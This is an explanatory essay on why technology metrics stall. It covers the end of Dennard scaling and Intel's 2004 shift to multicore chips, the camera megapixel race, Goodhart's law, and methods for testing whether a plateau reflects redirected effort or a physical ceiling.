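Under Dennard's rules, each time chip makers shrank transistors, they got a faster clock and twice as many transistors for the same power. If the voltage cannot be lowered, the same step doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even at the same clock speed, designers must remove 40% more heat or leave some of the new transistors idle.

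The rules also supported Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that without them, adding ever more transistors to a chip would eventually melt it.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through. This leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, typically about tenfold for each tenth of a volt. The rate depends on the transistor's temperature, not its size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor switches more slowly.

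Dennard's 1974 paper had noted the problem, but leakage in the large transistors of the time was too small to matter. Leakage had become significant by the 90-nanometre generation of 2004, when Dennard scaling ended, according to *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013). The layer that insulates a transistor's control electrode had also become so thin that electrons passed through it. The thinnest parts of a transistor were five or six layers of atoms thick, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report.

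Prescott, a 90-nanometre chip, used up to 115 watts at 3.8 GHz. AnandTech cites estimates that 35 to 50% of this was leakage, which means about 40 to 58 watts turned into heat without doing any work.

A faster clock was also becoming less useful. Signals could no longer cross the chip in one cycle, so designers had to add stages just to move data. Main memory got only about 10% faster each year while processors got 40 to 60% faster, so processors spent more and more cycles waiting for memory.

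Intel's work on clock speed began to yield smaller gains before the company moved its teams to other goals. The Pentium 4's clock speed doubled from 1.5 to 3.06 GHz in the two years to November 2002, then rose by 24% in the next two and a half years. Its score on a standard benchmark, SPECint2000, rose by 108% in the first period and 43% in the second. In 2002, Intel still expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz.

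### Intel changes direction in 2004

In January 2004, AnandTech reported from unnamed sources in Taipei that early samples of Tejas used about 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, roughly 50% more than Prescott at the same speed. The reporter wasn't sure of the figure and wondered whether the chip had two cores (complete processors on one piece of silicon). Later accounts often repeat the figure as fact, but a chip collector's page, *Intel Xeon Jayhawk*, says Intel cancelled the project just before it would have made the first working samples. The figure is best treated as a rumour, although Prescott's own power use makes it believable.

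On 7 May Intel cancelled Tejas and its server version, Jayhawk. A spokesman told eWeek that dual-core chips would be ready sooner than planned, so there was no point in asking customers to adopt Tejas first. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead attributed the cancellation to trouble with power use and with making fast chips by the 90-nanometre process. The New York Times reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Both explanations can be true, since the dual-core chips were more attractive partly because of Tejas's problems. Intel moved the Tejas engineers to the dual-core projects, which it brought forward by 12 to 18 months.

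Intel still planned to sell a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that year. In July it told computer makers that the chip would be at least three months late, as Morgenstern (2004) reported in *Intel Delays Highest-Speed Pentiums*. In October it cancelled the chip and said that 3.8 GHz would remain its top speed for the foreseeable future. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) quotes a spokesman insisting that the change had been under way for two or three years. The article still predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006.

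Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, told eWeek that a company can't keep running more transistors at higher speeds, because the heat becomes too great. Intel would build on its most efficient designs, use several cores and "leave the speed game on the side". People inside the company called this change the right-hand turn.

Intel's team in Israel had already developed an efficient design, the Pentium M, for laptops, where batteries and thin cases had always limited power. It performed nearly as well as a similarly ranked Pentium 4 on about a quarter of the power, according to *Intel Swaps Clock Speed for Power Efficiency* (Spooner, 2005). In August 2005, Intel was about to base all its main processors on this design, and it adopted performance per watt as its yardstick. The first of these chips went back to a 12-stage pipeline.

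### Why two slow cores can beat a fast one

Near the top of a chip's clock-speed range, engineers have to raise the voltage to raise the clock speed. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of clock speed. A core that runs 20% slower then uses only 51% as much power (0.8³). Two such cores use about as much power as the original, and together they can do 60% more work.

Two cores also make better use of the available transistors. Shekhar Borkar of Intel, quoted by AnandTech, estimated that doubling the size of a single processor made it about 40% faster, while two smaller processors could provide 70 to 80% more performance.

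These gains depend on dividing the work between the cores. If p is the share of a program's work that can run in parallel and n is the number of cores, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

A program that is 75% parallel runs 2.3 times as fast on four cores as on one, and no number of cores can make it run more than four times as fast. A program with no parallel work gains nothing from the second core and would take 25% longer on the slower cores in this example.

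### Clock speed and performance since 2004

Clock speed eventually crept up again. Semiconductor Engineering compared the fastest Pentium 4 with the 2014 Core i7-4790K, which its writer believed was the first Intel PC chip since then with a base clock of 4 GHz. The table also includes the 2024 Core i9-14900KS, one of the fastest-clocked desktop processors ever sold.

| Chip | Year | Cores | Highest clock speed | Power rating |
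|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 570J | 2004 | 1 | 3.8 GHz | 115 W |
| Core i7-4790K | 2014 | 4 | 4.4 GHz | 88 W |
| Core i9-14900KS | 2024 | 24 | 6.2 GHz | 150 W (base), 253 W (maximum) |

With all four cores at its base speed of 4 GHz, the 2014 chip completed 5.5 times as many cycles per watt as the Pentium 4. It also did more work in each cycle. Judging by Preshing's single-thread scores, work per cycle more than quadrupled between 2004 and 2011, although some of that gain came from better compilers and faster memory.

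Single-thread performance then grew more slowly. On common benchmarks, Intel's best desktop chips of 2024 were roughly twice as fast as the 4790K, a gain of about 7% a year. Higher clock speeds accounted for much of that gain, but clock speed was still a poor way to compare designs. Apple's M5 laptop chip of 2025 beat the 14900KS on single-thread benchmarks while running at only about 4.6 GHz.

Servers gained far more cores than desktops. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 had 192 cores and a power rating of 500 watts. The best evidence on performance per watt comes from the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. The leader in 2007 performed about 0.36 billion calculations per second per watt, and the leader in 2025 performed about 73 billion, a 200-fold gain. Most of the recent leaders use graphics processors, which have thousands of small arithmetic units. Energy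 efficiency improved much less for ordinary office programs.

### A physical limit and an economic ceiling

Overclockers, hobbyists who run chips above their rated speed, got Intel's Prescott chip to about 8 GHz by cooling it with liquid nitrogen. Since 2022 they have run newer Intel chips at about 9 GHz with liquid helium. Extreme cooling removes heat and also reduces leakage, which depends on temperature. Single transistors in laboratories had already passed 100 GHz by 2005.

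The 3.8 GHz limit on PC clock speed was economic, though it had a physical cause. At ordinary temperatures, engineers couldn't lower the voltage much below one volt without making chips leak too much current or run too slowly. As a result, each increase in clock speed added a lot of heat, and PC buyers wouldn't pay for the cooling. Some buyers of large servers would, and IBM sold them processors that ran at about 5 GHz.

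Intel recently raised its top clock speed to 6.2 GHz, partly by allowing its desktop chips to use more power, but only one or two of the 24 cores can run that fast at once. In 2024 Intel traced crashes in this family of chips to excessive voltage and extended the warranties. Its next desktop flagship had a top speed of 5.7 GHz.

More money for cooling might have doubled clock speeds, but it could not have sustained the old trend. Growth of 30% a year from 2004 would have reached about 720 GHz in 2024. At that clock speed, light travels only 0.4 mm per cycle, far less than the width of a processor. Semiconductor Engineering cites a 2002 forecast of 30 GHz by 2010, which was too high by a factor of more than six.

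AnandTech argued in 2005 that Intel's own choices had made the problem worse. Prescott's very long pipeline needed extra circuits, which leaked, while AMD's rival Athlon 64 had much less trouble with leakage. AnandTech expected new insulating materials to bring leakage under control and concluded that a single fast core still had a future. Intel introduced those materials in 2007, and they greatly reduced leakage through the insulating layer. But they didn't address the threshold voltage, so the supply voltage stayed near one volt and clock speeds didn't resume their old growth. A better design would probably have let Intel raise clock speeds somewhat further in 2004, but not for long.

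### What users lost

On one reading, computing only changed its measure of progress. Transistors kept getting smaller, chips did more work per watt, and clock speed had always been a crude measure. Barrett presented the change roughly this way, and this reading fits laptops, phones and data centres well.

*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) described the same events as a loss. For decades, programs had sped up whenever their users bought a new computer, without any work by programmers. Most programs in 2004 used only one core, so programmers would have to rewrite them to do several things at once to benefit from the new chips. Such rewriting is difficult and prone to errors that appear only occasionally, and it is impossible for some programs because each step needs the result of the one before.

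If single-thread performance had kept growing by 50% a year after February 2004, it would have risen almost 20-fold by June 2011. It rose only about fourfold, so a program that used one core ran at about a fifth of the speed it would have reached at the earlier growth rate.

Progress slowed for users mainly because Dennard scaling ended, and moving engineers to other work contributed little. If Intel had finished Tejas and reached the 5 GHz it first hoped for, the clock would have run about 30% faster than Prescott's, but the longer pipeline would have wasted some of that gain. The switch to several cores made up some of the loss for users whose programs could use them.

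Sutter correctly expected 4 GHz chips to arrive someday but not in 2005. He was too pessimistic in thinking that programs that use one core probably wouldn't get much faster for the time being, except from larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip). Their speed grew by about 20% a year until 2011. He was right that programming languages would have to adapt. C++ had no standard way to run tasks in parallel when he wrote, and it got one in 2011.

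### The forecast of dark silicon

If voltage can't fall, adding cores eventually causes the same heat problem as raising the clock speed. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to estimate how soon this would happen. They use the term dark silicon for the part of a chip that has to stay off to keep the chip from using too much power.

The researchers started from a four-core Intel processor of 2008 and kept the area and power available to its cores constant, at 111 mm² and 125 watts. They combined three models. The first predicted how transistors would improve over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, and the second gave the best trade-offs between a core's speed, size and power. The third calculated how fast different combinations of cores would run 12 programs suited to parallel processing. For each program and generation, the researchers picked the best of about 800 designs.

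Doubling performance in every generation would have made the last chip 32 times as fast as the first. Under the industry's official forecast for transistors, the best designs were only 7.9 times as fast after ten years, and more than half of the chip was dark, or unused. Under a more cautious forecast, they were 3.7 times as fast. The main obstacle was limited parallelism. Under the official forecast, the ideal chip had 442 cores, but 35 cores achieved 90% of its speed.

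The cautious forecast was more accurate on clock speed. It implied 3.8 GHz for the 22-nanometre generation, while the official forecast implied 7.6 GHz. Intel's 22-nanometre 4790K ran at 4.0 to 4.4 GHz.

It probably did better on performance too. Intel's mainstream flagship of 2018, the Core i9-9900K, had twice as many cores as the 2008 chip, a somewhat faster clock and perhaps 40% more work per cycle. That makes it three to four times as fast on a program that divides well across cores. Intel was still using a 14-nanometre process in 2018, when the study expected 8 nanometres.

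The study also raised the possibility that the multicore era would last only a decade, from 2004 to 2014. It lasted longer, as the 192-core server chip shows, but that chip's power budget is four times the forecast's, so it doesn't refute the calculation. Many cores are also more useful for server programs, which often handle thousands of separate requests, than for the 12 programs in the study.

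Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought chips were more likely to get smaller than to have large areas permanently switched off, and chips with such areas never became common. Designers instead filled much of the space with cache, which uses little power, and with specialised circuits that stay off until needed, such as those for decoding video. They also let one core run faster while the others are idle, which is how the 14900KS reaches 6.2 GHz.

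## Camera megapixels and the gap between tracked figures and producers' goals

Computer buyers followed clock speed for years, although it was a poor guide to how fast a chip would run their programs. They had sensible reasons to do so, since manufacturers advertised it, every brand used the same unit, and anyone could compare a new machine with an old one. Outsiders tend to follow figures that are easy to get and compare and have a long history. Better measures often lack one of these advantages. For example, outsiders can't use pretraining loss if a developer keeps it secret.

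Inexperienced buyers probably depend on such figures most. *Product selection* (2012), a summary of research by Nam, Wang and Lee, reports that people who know little about a product typically choose based on differences that are easy to compare. The research covered several electronic products, including digital cameras. The headline metric for cameras was the megapixel count, which is how many million pixels (dots) a picture contains.

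Producers have reason to raise a headline metric only while that pays better than improving something else. At first, the metric may be a good guide to quality. A 2-megapixel picture is about 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, so at 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for sharp prints, it makes a print of only about 5 by 4 inches. Anyone who wanted a larger print could see the benefit of more pixels. A 12-megapixel picture, however, makes a print of about 13 by 10 inches and has more pixels than a 4K television can display at once.

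By then, a higher megapixel count made little difference that an ordinary buyer could see, although nobody had changed how megapixels were counted. A manufacturer could then work on better lenses or less grainy pictures while its megapixel count stayed the same.

### When producers chase the number

Goodhart's law describes nearly the opposite problem. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern with the broader version that became popular in the 1990s, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

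A figure such as megapixel count keeps rising while producers are trying to raise it, which leads outsiders to overestimate progress. It stalls once producers lose interest in it, and outsiders then underestimate progress.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Cameras provide examples of all four:

- **Regressional:** the figure is only loosely related to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players on height alone will get some bad ones, and a buyer who picks cameras on megapixels alone will get some with bad lenses.
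- **Extremal:** the relationship breaks down at extreme values, as it may when pixels become very small.
- **Causal:** the figure and the goal rise together for some other reason. Early cameras with many megapixels were often expensive models with good lenses, so adding pixels to a cheap camera didn't make it as good.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the figure. In 2000 Fujifilm sold a camera, the FinePix 4700, that saved 4.3-megapixel pictures from a sensor with only 2.4 million pixels. Fujifilm argued that its unusual pixel layout recorded extra detail, so this was not purely a trick.

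In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the figure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the figure and the goal, with harm more likely if very large gaps are not too rare.

### The megapixel race

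Canon's PowerShot G series was its best line of compact cameras for enthusiasts. Apart from the G1 X (2012), which had a much larger sensor, the models from the G1 (2000) to the G16 (2013) had sensors of almost the same size. More megapixels therefore meant smaller pixels, which engineers measure in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre.

| Model | Year | Megapixels | Approximate pixel width |
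|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2000 | 3.3 | 3.5 µm |
| G5 | 2003 | 5 | 2.8 µm |
| G7 | 2006 | 10 | 2.0 µm |
| G10 | 2008 | 14.7 | 1.7 µm |
| G11 | 2009 | 10 | 2.0 µm |
| G16 | 2013 | 12 | 1.9 µm |

The megapixel count of digital cameras grew by about 20% a year until 2008. Phones followed a similar path a few years later. Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007, had a 2-megapixel camera, and the 2011 model had 8 megapixels.

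Manufacturers had good reason to advertise megapixel counts. Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Specification Seeking*, showed that specifications influence people's choices even when they can try the products. In one experiment, students at a Chinese university chose between two versions of the same picture, one with more vivid colours and one sharper. PCR's *The bigger the number, the more think it is the best* (2008) reports that only 25% chose the sharper one. More than half chose it when the researchers gave a pixel figure for it based on the sensor's diagonal. When they said its camera had more megapixels, 75% did.

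The students could see both pictures the whole time. Hsee and colleagues found that specifications influenced whether people chose a product more than how much they liked it, so a buyer might pay for extra megapixels without enjoying the photographs more. Hsee said in Time's *Swaying Shoppers* that specifications can be very misleading even if marketers are honest.

### Canon cuts the count

In August 2009 Canon announced the G11, which had 10 megapixels, down from 14.7 in the G10. The Register (2009) welcomed the cut, arguing that the megapixel race had forced manufacturers to use more complex noise reduction, which harmed picture quality. Noise is the random speckling in photographs taken in dim light, and software that removes it tends to remove fine detail too.

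Canon claimed that the G11 improved on the G10's noise performance by up to two stops, according to CreativePro's *Canon Announces the PowerShot G11*. Each stop is a factor of two in light, so the G11 should have matched the G10's noise performance with as little as a quarter of the light. Cameralabs' *Canon PowerShot G11* describes the lower megapixel count as an idea borrowed from Panasonic. Canon's website still called the 10-megapixel sensor "ultra high-resolution".

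In *Canon G11 compact loses five megapixels*, TechRadar asked whether the new camera marked the end of the resolution race. The race continued, at least for cheaper cameras, and by 2014 Canon was selling basic 20-megapixel compacts with a sensor about a third smaller than the G11's. Canon had lowered the megapixel count for enthusiasts but kept raising it for casual buyers, as one would expect from the research by Nam, Wang and Lee.

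### What small pixels cost

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of 100, or 1%, and one that collects 100 has noise of 10, or 10%. Levoy and Pritch (2018) point out in *Night Sight* that this shot noise would exist even if the sensor's electronics were perfect.

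Each G11 pixel had about 47% more area than a G10 pixel, so in the same light it collected about 47% more photons, or just over half a stop. This raised its ratio of signal to shot noise by about 21%. Even per pixel, the larger area explains only part of the two-stop improvement that Canon claimed.

The difference in shot noise between large and small pixels disappears over the whole picture. Suppose a large pixel collects 400 photons, with noise of 20, or 5%. Four small pixels in the same space collect 100 each, with noise of 10, or 10%. Together they collect 400 photons with noise of √(4 × 10²) = 20, which is again 5%. According to Fstoppers' *Pixel Pitch*, viewing two pictures at the same final size has this effect because it averages the small pixels together. Clarkvision compares pixels to buckets under funnels in the rain. The width of the funnel, which represents the lens opening,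 determines how much water a bucket gets.

Small pixels do have one disadvantage: the electronics add a little read noise to every pixel they read, though the effect is tiny except in deep shadow. *Big vs little pixels*, a computer simulation, assumes 1.5 electrons of read noise per pixel, whatever its size. If every detected photon releases one electron, replacing a large pixel with four small ones raises total noise by 3% when the four together detect 100 photons, and by 25% when they detect 10.

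Tests of real cameras mostly support this. The review site DPReview compared two Sony cameras with same-size sensors of 12 and 61 megapixels. In prints of equal size, the noise was very similar and the 61-megapixel camera recorded more detail, according to RedShark News' *Low resolution sensors are not better in low light*. Amateur Photographer's *Pixels vs noise* also found similar noise on A4 prints, but still preferred the 12-megapixel camera, which had better contrast and more accurate colours in very dim light. However, both sensors are about 20 times the area of the G11's, and RedShark News warns that small sensors with densely packed pixels are at a disadvantage.

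Diffraction limits how much detail extra pixels can record. Light spreads out slightly as it passes through the lens opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small spot:

spot diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × f-number

The f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening, so a higher f-number means a narrower opening. At f/2.8, diffraction spreads a point of green light (wavelength about 0.55 µm) into a spot 3.8 µm across, a little more than two of the G10's pixels. At f/8, the spot is 10.7 µm across, more than six pixels. With smaller pixels, diffraction becomes a problem at wider openings (Lensrentals, *Sensor Size Matters*, 2012).

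A pixel narrower than the spot can still record detail, because neighbouring spots can overlap and still leave a faint pattern. The strict limit is a pixel width of half the wavelength times the f-number, which is 0.77 µm at f/2.8 and 2.2 µm at f/8. At f/8 even the G11's 2.0 µm pixels were finer than the limit, so the G10's extra pixels recorded almost no additional detail. At f/2.8 they could have recorded some, if the lens was good enough. The sensor's colour filters complicate this a little, since each pixel records only one colour.

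The increase from 10 to 14.7 megapixels on this sensor therefore looks more like the weak form of Goodhart's law than the strong one. The extra pixels were often useless, but they needn't have made the whole picture much noisier. Heavy-handed software probably caused much of the harm that The Register described. Most of the G11's improvement presumably came from a more sensitive sensor and better processing, both of which Canon could also have used with more pixels.

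### What phone makers improved at 12 megapixels

The iPhone's main camera reached 12 megapixels in 2015 and stayed there until 2022. Google's phones had about the same count from 2015 to 2021, and Samsung cut its main Galaxy model from 16 megapixels to 12 in 2016. Higher counts were already possible, since Nokia had sold a 41-megapixel phone in 2012 and Sony was selling a 23-megapixel one in 2015.

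Apple used larger pixels and a wider lens opening instead of adding megapixels. The pixels of its best main camera grew from 1.22 µm in 2015 to 1.9 µm in 2021, so a sensor with the same pixel count had 2.4 times the area. The lens went from f/2.2 to f/1.5, which lets 2.2 times as much light reach each square millimetre of the sensor. Together these changes gave the camera about five times as much light in the same exposure.

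Manufacturers also made sensors that waste less light. In an ordinary sensor, metal wiring in front of the light-sensitive layer blocks some of the light, so a back-illuminated sensor puts the wiring behind that layer. In 2008 Sony claimed that its back-illuminated prototype was twice as sensitive as its ordinary sensor with the same 1.75 µm pixel size, and had lower noise. Large pixels gain less because the wiring covers a smaller share of their area. Back-illuminated sensors soon spread to phones, and Canon used one in the G16.

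Phones still had little room for a larger lens. Liba, Murthy and colleagues, in *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light*, note that a wider lens opening usually needs a longer path for the light, which conflicts with buyers' preference for thin phones. Engineers at Google instead collected more light by taking several pictures.

Google introduced this technique, HDR+, in 2014. *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) explains how it works. The phone takes two to eight pictures with the same exposure, short enough to keep detail in the bright areas. The software picks the sharpest of the first three and divides it into small tiles. For each tile, it finds the matching part of every other picture and averages in whatever agrees with the tile. It then brightens the shadows.

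Averaging n pictures divides random noise by √n. A perfect merge of eight would cut noise to 35% of its original level, the same improvement as collecting eight times as much light, or three stops. The gain is smaller when something moves, because the software then relies mostly on a single picture.

Turning a burst of pictures into one photograph takes a lot of processing. At 13 megapixels, a burst of eight pictures contains 104 megapixels of data, and the phone needed 2.5 to 4 seconds to process a burst. A 48-megapixel sensor would have produced about four times as much data. A lower pixel count therefore left more computing power and memory for extra frames, although Hasinoff and colleagues don't say this was why the count stayed low.

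The developers of HDR+ admit that it is difficult to prove their photographs are better in general. They cite good reviews and say HDR+ scored higher than most competing systems in evaluations by independent agencies. They also published several thousand bursts so that others could compare results. Monod, Delon and Veit later released their own version of the software in *An Analysis and Implementation of the HDR+ Burst Denoising Method* (2021).

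Night Sight, which Google released in November 2018, extended the method to much darker scenes. Levoy and Pritch say picture quality begins to suffer at 30 lux on phones that take single pictures (lux measures the light falling on a surface). Phones that merge several pictures can do well down to 3 lux, roughly candlelight, and Google aimed for 0.3 lux with Night Sight. These figures are the developers' own judgements of acceptable quality, so the hundredfold difference between 30 and 0.3 lux isn't a measured reduction in noise.

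In an example at about 0.4 lux, HDR+ took six pictures of 0.14 seconds each, or 0.84 seconds in all. Night Sight took 13 of 0.33 seconds, or 4.3 seconds in all, so it collected about five times as much light. This should improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of at least 2.3 if both merge their pictures perfectly. Longer exposures also blur moving subjects, so the phone measures movement beforehand and shortens the exposures if there is a lot.

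Night Sight also worked on the original Pixel of 2016, with shorter exposures because that phone couldn't steady its lens. Owners of a two-year-old phone got better night photographs without any change to the sensor or its pixel count.

### The return of high counts

In 2018 Sony announced a 48-megapixel phone sensor with pixels only 0.8 µm wide. The sensor puts each group of four neighbouring pixels under a filter of one colour. In dim light the camera combines each group into one 1.6 µm pixel, a technique called pixel binning, and saves a 12-megapixel picture. In bright light it can use all 48 million pixels separately, but software then has to work out more of the missing colours. Samsung followed with 108 megapixels in 2019 and 200 in 2021, and the largest of these sensors combine pixels in groups of nine or 16. A 2012 Nokia phone had already combined pixels in software.

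A 48-megapixel sensor that bins its pixels in fours collects no more light than a 12-megapixel sensor of the same size. As in the 400-photon example, four small pixels together collect as much light as one large one. When Apple moved to 48 megapixels with the iPhone 14 Pro in 2022, it used a sensor with 65% more area than the previous year's, but the lens opening was narrower, at f/1.78 instead of f/1.5. The camera therefore collected only about 17% more light, and none of that gain came from the higher pixel count.

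The extra pixels help in bright light, mainly with zooming. The middle quarter of a 48-megapixel picture is a 12-megapixel picture that covers half the width of the scene, so a phone can offer a twofold zoom without a second lens. Apple introduced this feature on the same phone. Because binning removed most of the penalty in dim light, buyers could have more detail in daylight and give up very little. I think this shifted the trade-off frontier, and so counts as progress.

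The case for 200 megapixels is weaker. Samsung's 2023 Galaxy S23 Ultra has 0.6 µm pixels behind an f/1.7 lens, whose diffraction spot is 2.3 µm across, or nearly four pixels. At f/1.7, diffraction prevents any further gain in detail only when pixels are smaller than 0.47 µm, so an excellent lens could still deliver a little extra detail in strong light. The phone saves 12-megapixel pictures by default, and many owners probably never change the setting.

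The advertised count has also changed meaning. It used to be the size of the saved picture, and now it is often only the number of pixels on the sensor. A chart that combines the two will show a sudden jump, much as American horsepower ratings dropped suddenly around 1972.

Comparing phones by megapixel count can be badly misleading. In 2021 Xiaomi sold the 108-megapixel Redmi Note 10 Pro for less than $300, while Apple's 12-megapixel iPhone 13 Pro cost $999. Judging by their sensor sizes and lens openings, the iPhone's main camera collected about a third more light. The high count on a phone like Xiaomi's probably helped its advertising more than its photographs.

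## Tests that separate redirected effort from a ceiling

Anyone can excuse a plateau by saying that engineers had turned to another goal. The claim is hard to refute, because a product has many qualities and at least one has usually improved while the headline metric was flat. Phone makers could point to better night photographs, but the maker of a product that had reached its limit could probably point to some improvement too. The claim is therefore worth making only if a test could show it to be false.

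The table lists six tests and what three explanations predict for each. The third explanation, failed attempts, is that engineers kept trying to raise the metric with methods that could have worked, but carried them out badly.

| Test | Question | Redirected effort | Ceiling | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Did a companion metric speed up when the headline metric stalled? | Yes | Often, once engineers give up | Usually not |
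| Frontier | Could later products have had more of the headline metric with their other qualities unchanged? | Often | No | Not from the producers that failed |
| Specialist | Do people who value this metric alone still get more of it? | Yes, at about the old price | No, or only at a steep price | Perhaps, from a better producer |
| Effort | Did spending or staff on the metric fall? | Yes, before the gains shrank | Only after the gains shrank | No |
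| Timing | Did a change in price, law or opportunity come shortly before the stall? | Yes | Only by chance | Only by chance |
| Return | Did the metric respond when effort returned? | Yes | Not without a new method | Yes, if the work was better |

### How each test can mislead

The companion test is the easiest to apply and to pass. Engineers who hit a limit usually move to other work, so the companion metric may improve faster even when the headline metric has reached a ceiling. Steady improvement does not pass, because a quality that improved just as fast before the stall did not benefit from it.

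The companion metric should also be independent of the headline metric. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measure an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats. They report that productivity rose enough for operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each new aircraft. This productivity measure can't be a companion metric for speed because it includes speed. Cost per passenger-mile is a better choice, but it isn't fully independent of speed, because a faster aircraft spreads its crew's wages over more miles.

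A positive result on the frontier test rules out a ceiling at the level the metric had reached. A negative result is less conclusive, because if all research went into other qualities, nobody may have found a way to raise the headline metric even though it was possible.

The specialist test has to consider what specialists spent and gave up as well as what they achieved. In the mid-1980s, Formula One teams got more than 1,000 horsepower from 1.5-litre engines, a few years after the average new American car had dropped to about 100, so no physical limit was holding car engines at that level. But some of the racing engines had to last only a few laps, which makes them a poor guide to what a family car could have had at a reasonable cost. The test gives no result if no specialist is trying to improve the metric.

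The effort test depends on whether effort moved before or after the metric slowed. At Intel, clock speed was already growing more slowly when the company moved its engineers, so the move is weak evidence that Intel acted by choice rather than because of a ceiling. Companies also rarely publish what they spend on improving each feature of a product. When designers accept a lower speed to save fuel, no budget changes, so spending data would not show the choice.

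The timing test is weak if an analyst looks for a matching event after the fact. Suppose a price shock, a new law or an important invention occurs in one year out of five, and the analyst accepts any such event from the year of the stall or the three years before. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, even if none is related to the stall.

Choosing the event and the delay in advance avoids this problem. Newell and colleagues did so when they tested whether energy prices had changed the frontier for household appliances, using a three-year delay based on published estimates of how long a redesign takes. For the average efficiency of the models on sale, they had no theory of the right delay and selected it by statistical criteria, which gave five years for room air conditioners, one for central ones and three for water heaters. They also warn that their variable for efficiency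 standards only marks a period of years, so it could reflect anything else that happened then.

A positive return test is the most convincing result, but it comes too late for anyone who has to decide during the plateau. It can also mislead if a new method arrives at the same time as the new funding, because the method may have lifted a real ceiling.

### Measuring the frontier

The frontier test requires an estimate of what a product could have been, and researchers have two main ways to make one. The older is hedonic regression, which relates a product's price to its qualities. Newell and colleagues used it for appliances, and Knittel's equation for cars has the same structure, with fuel economy in place of price.

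Researchers can also use a product's date in place of its price. *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972) is an early example, on aircraft turbine engines, and later researchers used regression to predict when new fighter jets would first fly. In the equation from *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006), each extra Mach number of top speed moves the predicted date about seven years later.

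All such equations can mislead if they omit a quality that designers gave up. The frontier then seems to have shifted when the design only moved along it. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) estimated equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that omitted variables made the approach unreliable.

The second method, data envelopment analysis, compares a product with the best weighted mix of other products, where the weights add up to 1. It doesn't put a fixed value on each quality. The analyst finds the largest number φ for which some mix has at least φ times the product's value on every quality. If φ is below 1, no mix matches the product on every quality.

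Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, apply this to American fighters. They use four qualities: top speed, flying time between failures, payload, and the range of the missiles that the aircraft fires at targets beyond the pilot's sight. For the F-15, compared with aircraft from before 1960, φ is 0.30. The best mix of earlier fighters therefore reached only 30% of its performance, and the F-15 was 1/0.30, or 3.33, times as advanced. The earlier fighters had improved by an average of 6.9% a year. At that rate the improvement would take

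ln(3.33) / ln(1.069) = 18 years

The benchmark for the F-15 dates from 1956, so the forecast for its first flight is 1974. It first flew in 1972, which means progress was slightly faster than the earlier trend. If an aircraft first flew years after its forecast date, that would suggest progress had slowed.

Inman and colleagues used the method to predict when seven fighters would first fly and missed by 3.7 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for their regression. One of their larger errors was the F-5E, which looks five times as advanced as the pre-1960 frontier and seems to have flown seven years early. Its designers had sacrificed range, which wasn't among the four qualities, so the trade-off looked like a large advance in technology. The F-5E's range was 120 miles, the shortest of any aircraft in the study.

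Airliners show the opposite error. Lim and colleagues score them on range, seats, fuel efficiency per passenger, top speed and cruising speed, and their figures imply that the performance frontier advanced by only about 0.2% a year. By this score, the DC-8-55 of 1965 was less than 4% behind the best airliners of 2007. A mix of later aircraft gets credit only for the percentage by which it beats the old aircraft on every quality at once. Since speed hardly rose, the score barely moves however much fuel the newer aircraft save. An analyst who includes a stalled headline metric among the qualities can therefore mistake a change of priorities for the end of progress. It is better to hold speed constant and measure how the other qualities changed.

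The scores can also depend on the software, because several mixes sometimes fit equally well but contain aircraft of different ages. The forecast for the F-14 shifts by three years depending on which mix the program selects.

### How often progress levels off

In their published 2005 article on 14 technologies from four markets, Sood and Tellis found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Progress did not follow a single S-curve, which usually treats a plateau late in a technology's life as permanent. Their 2004 paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, examined the same idea with performance data on 23 technologies.

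*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, covers 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each market, the researchers chose the quality that mattered most to consumers, such as light per watt for lamps, and recorded the best product on sale each year. They then built a model in which a technology's performance stays flat for some time, improves in one step and stays flat again. They held back the last five years of data for each technology, and their model predicted those years better than traditional S-shaped curves did.

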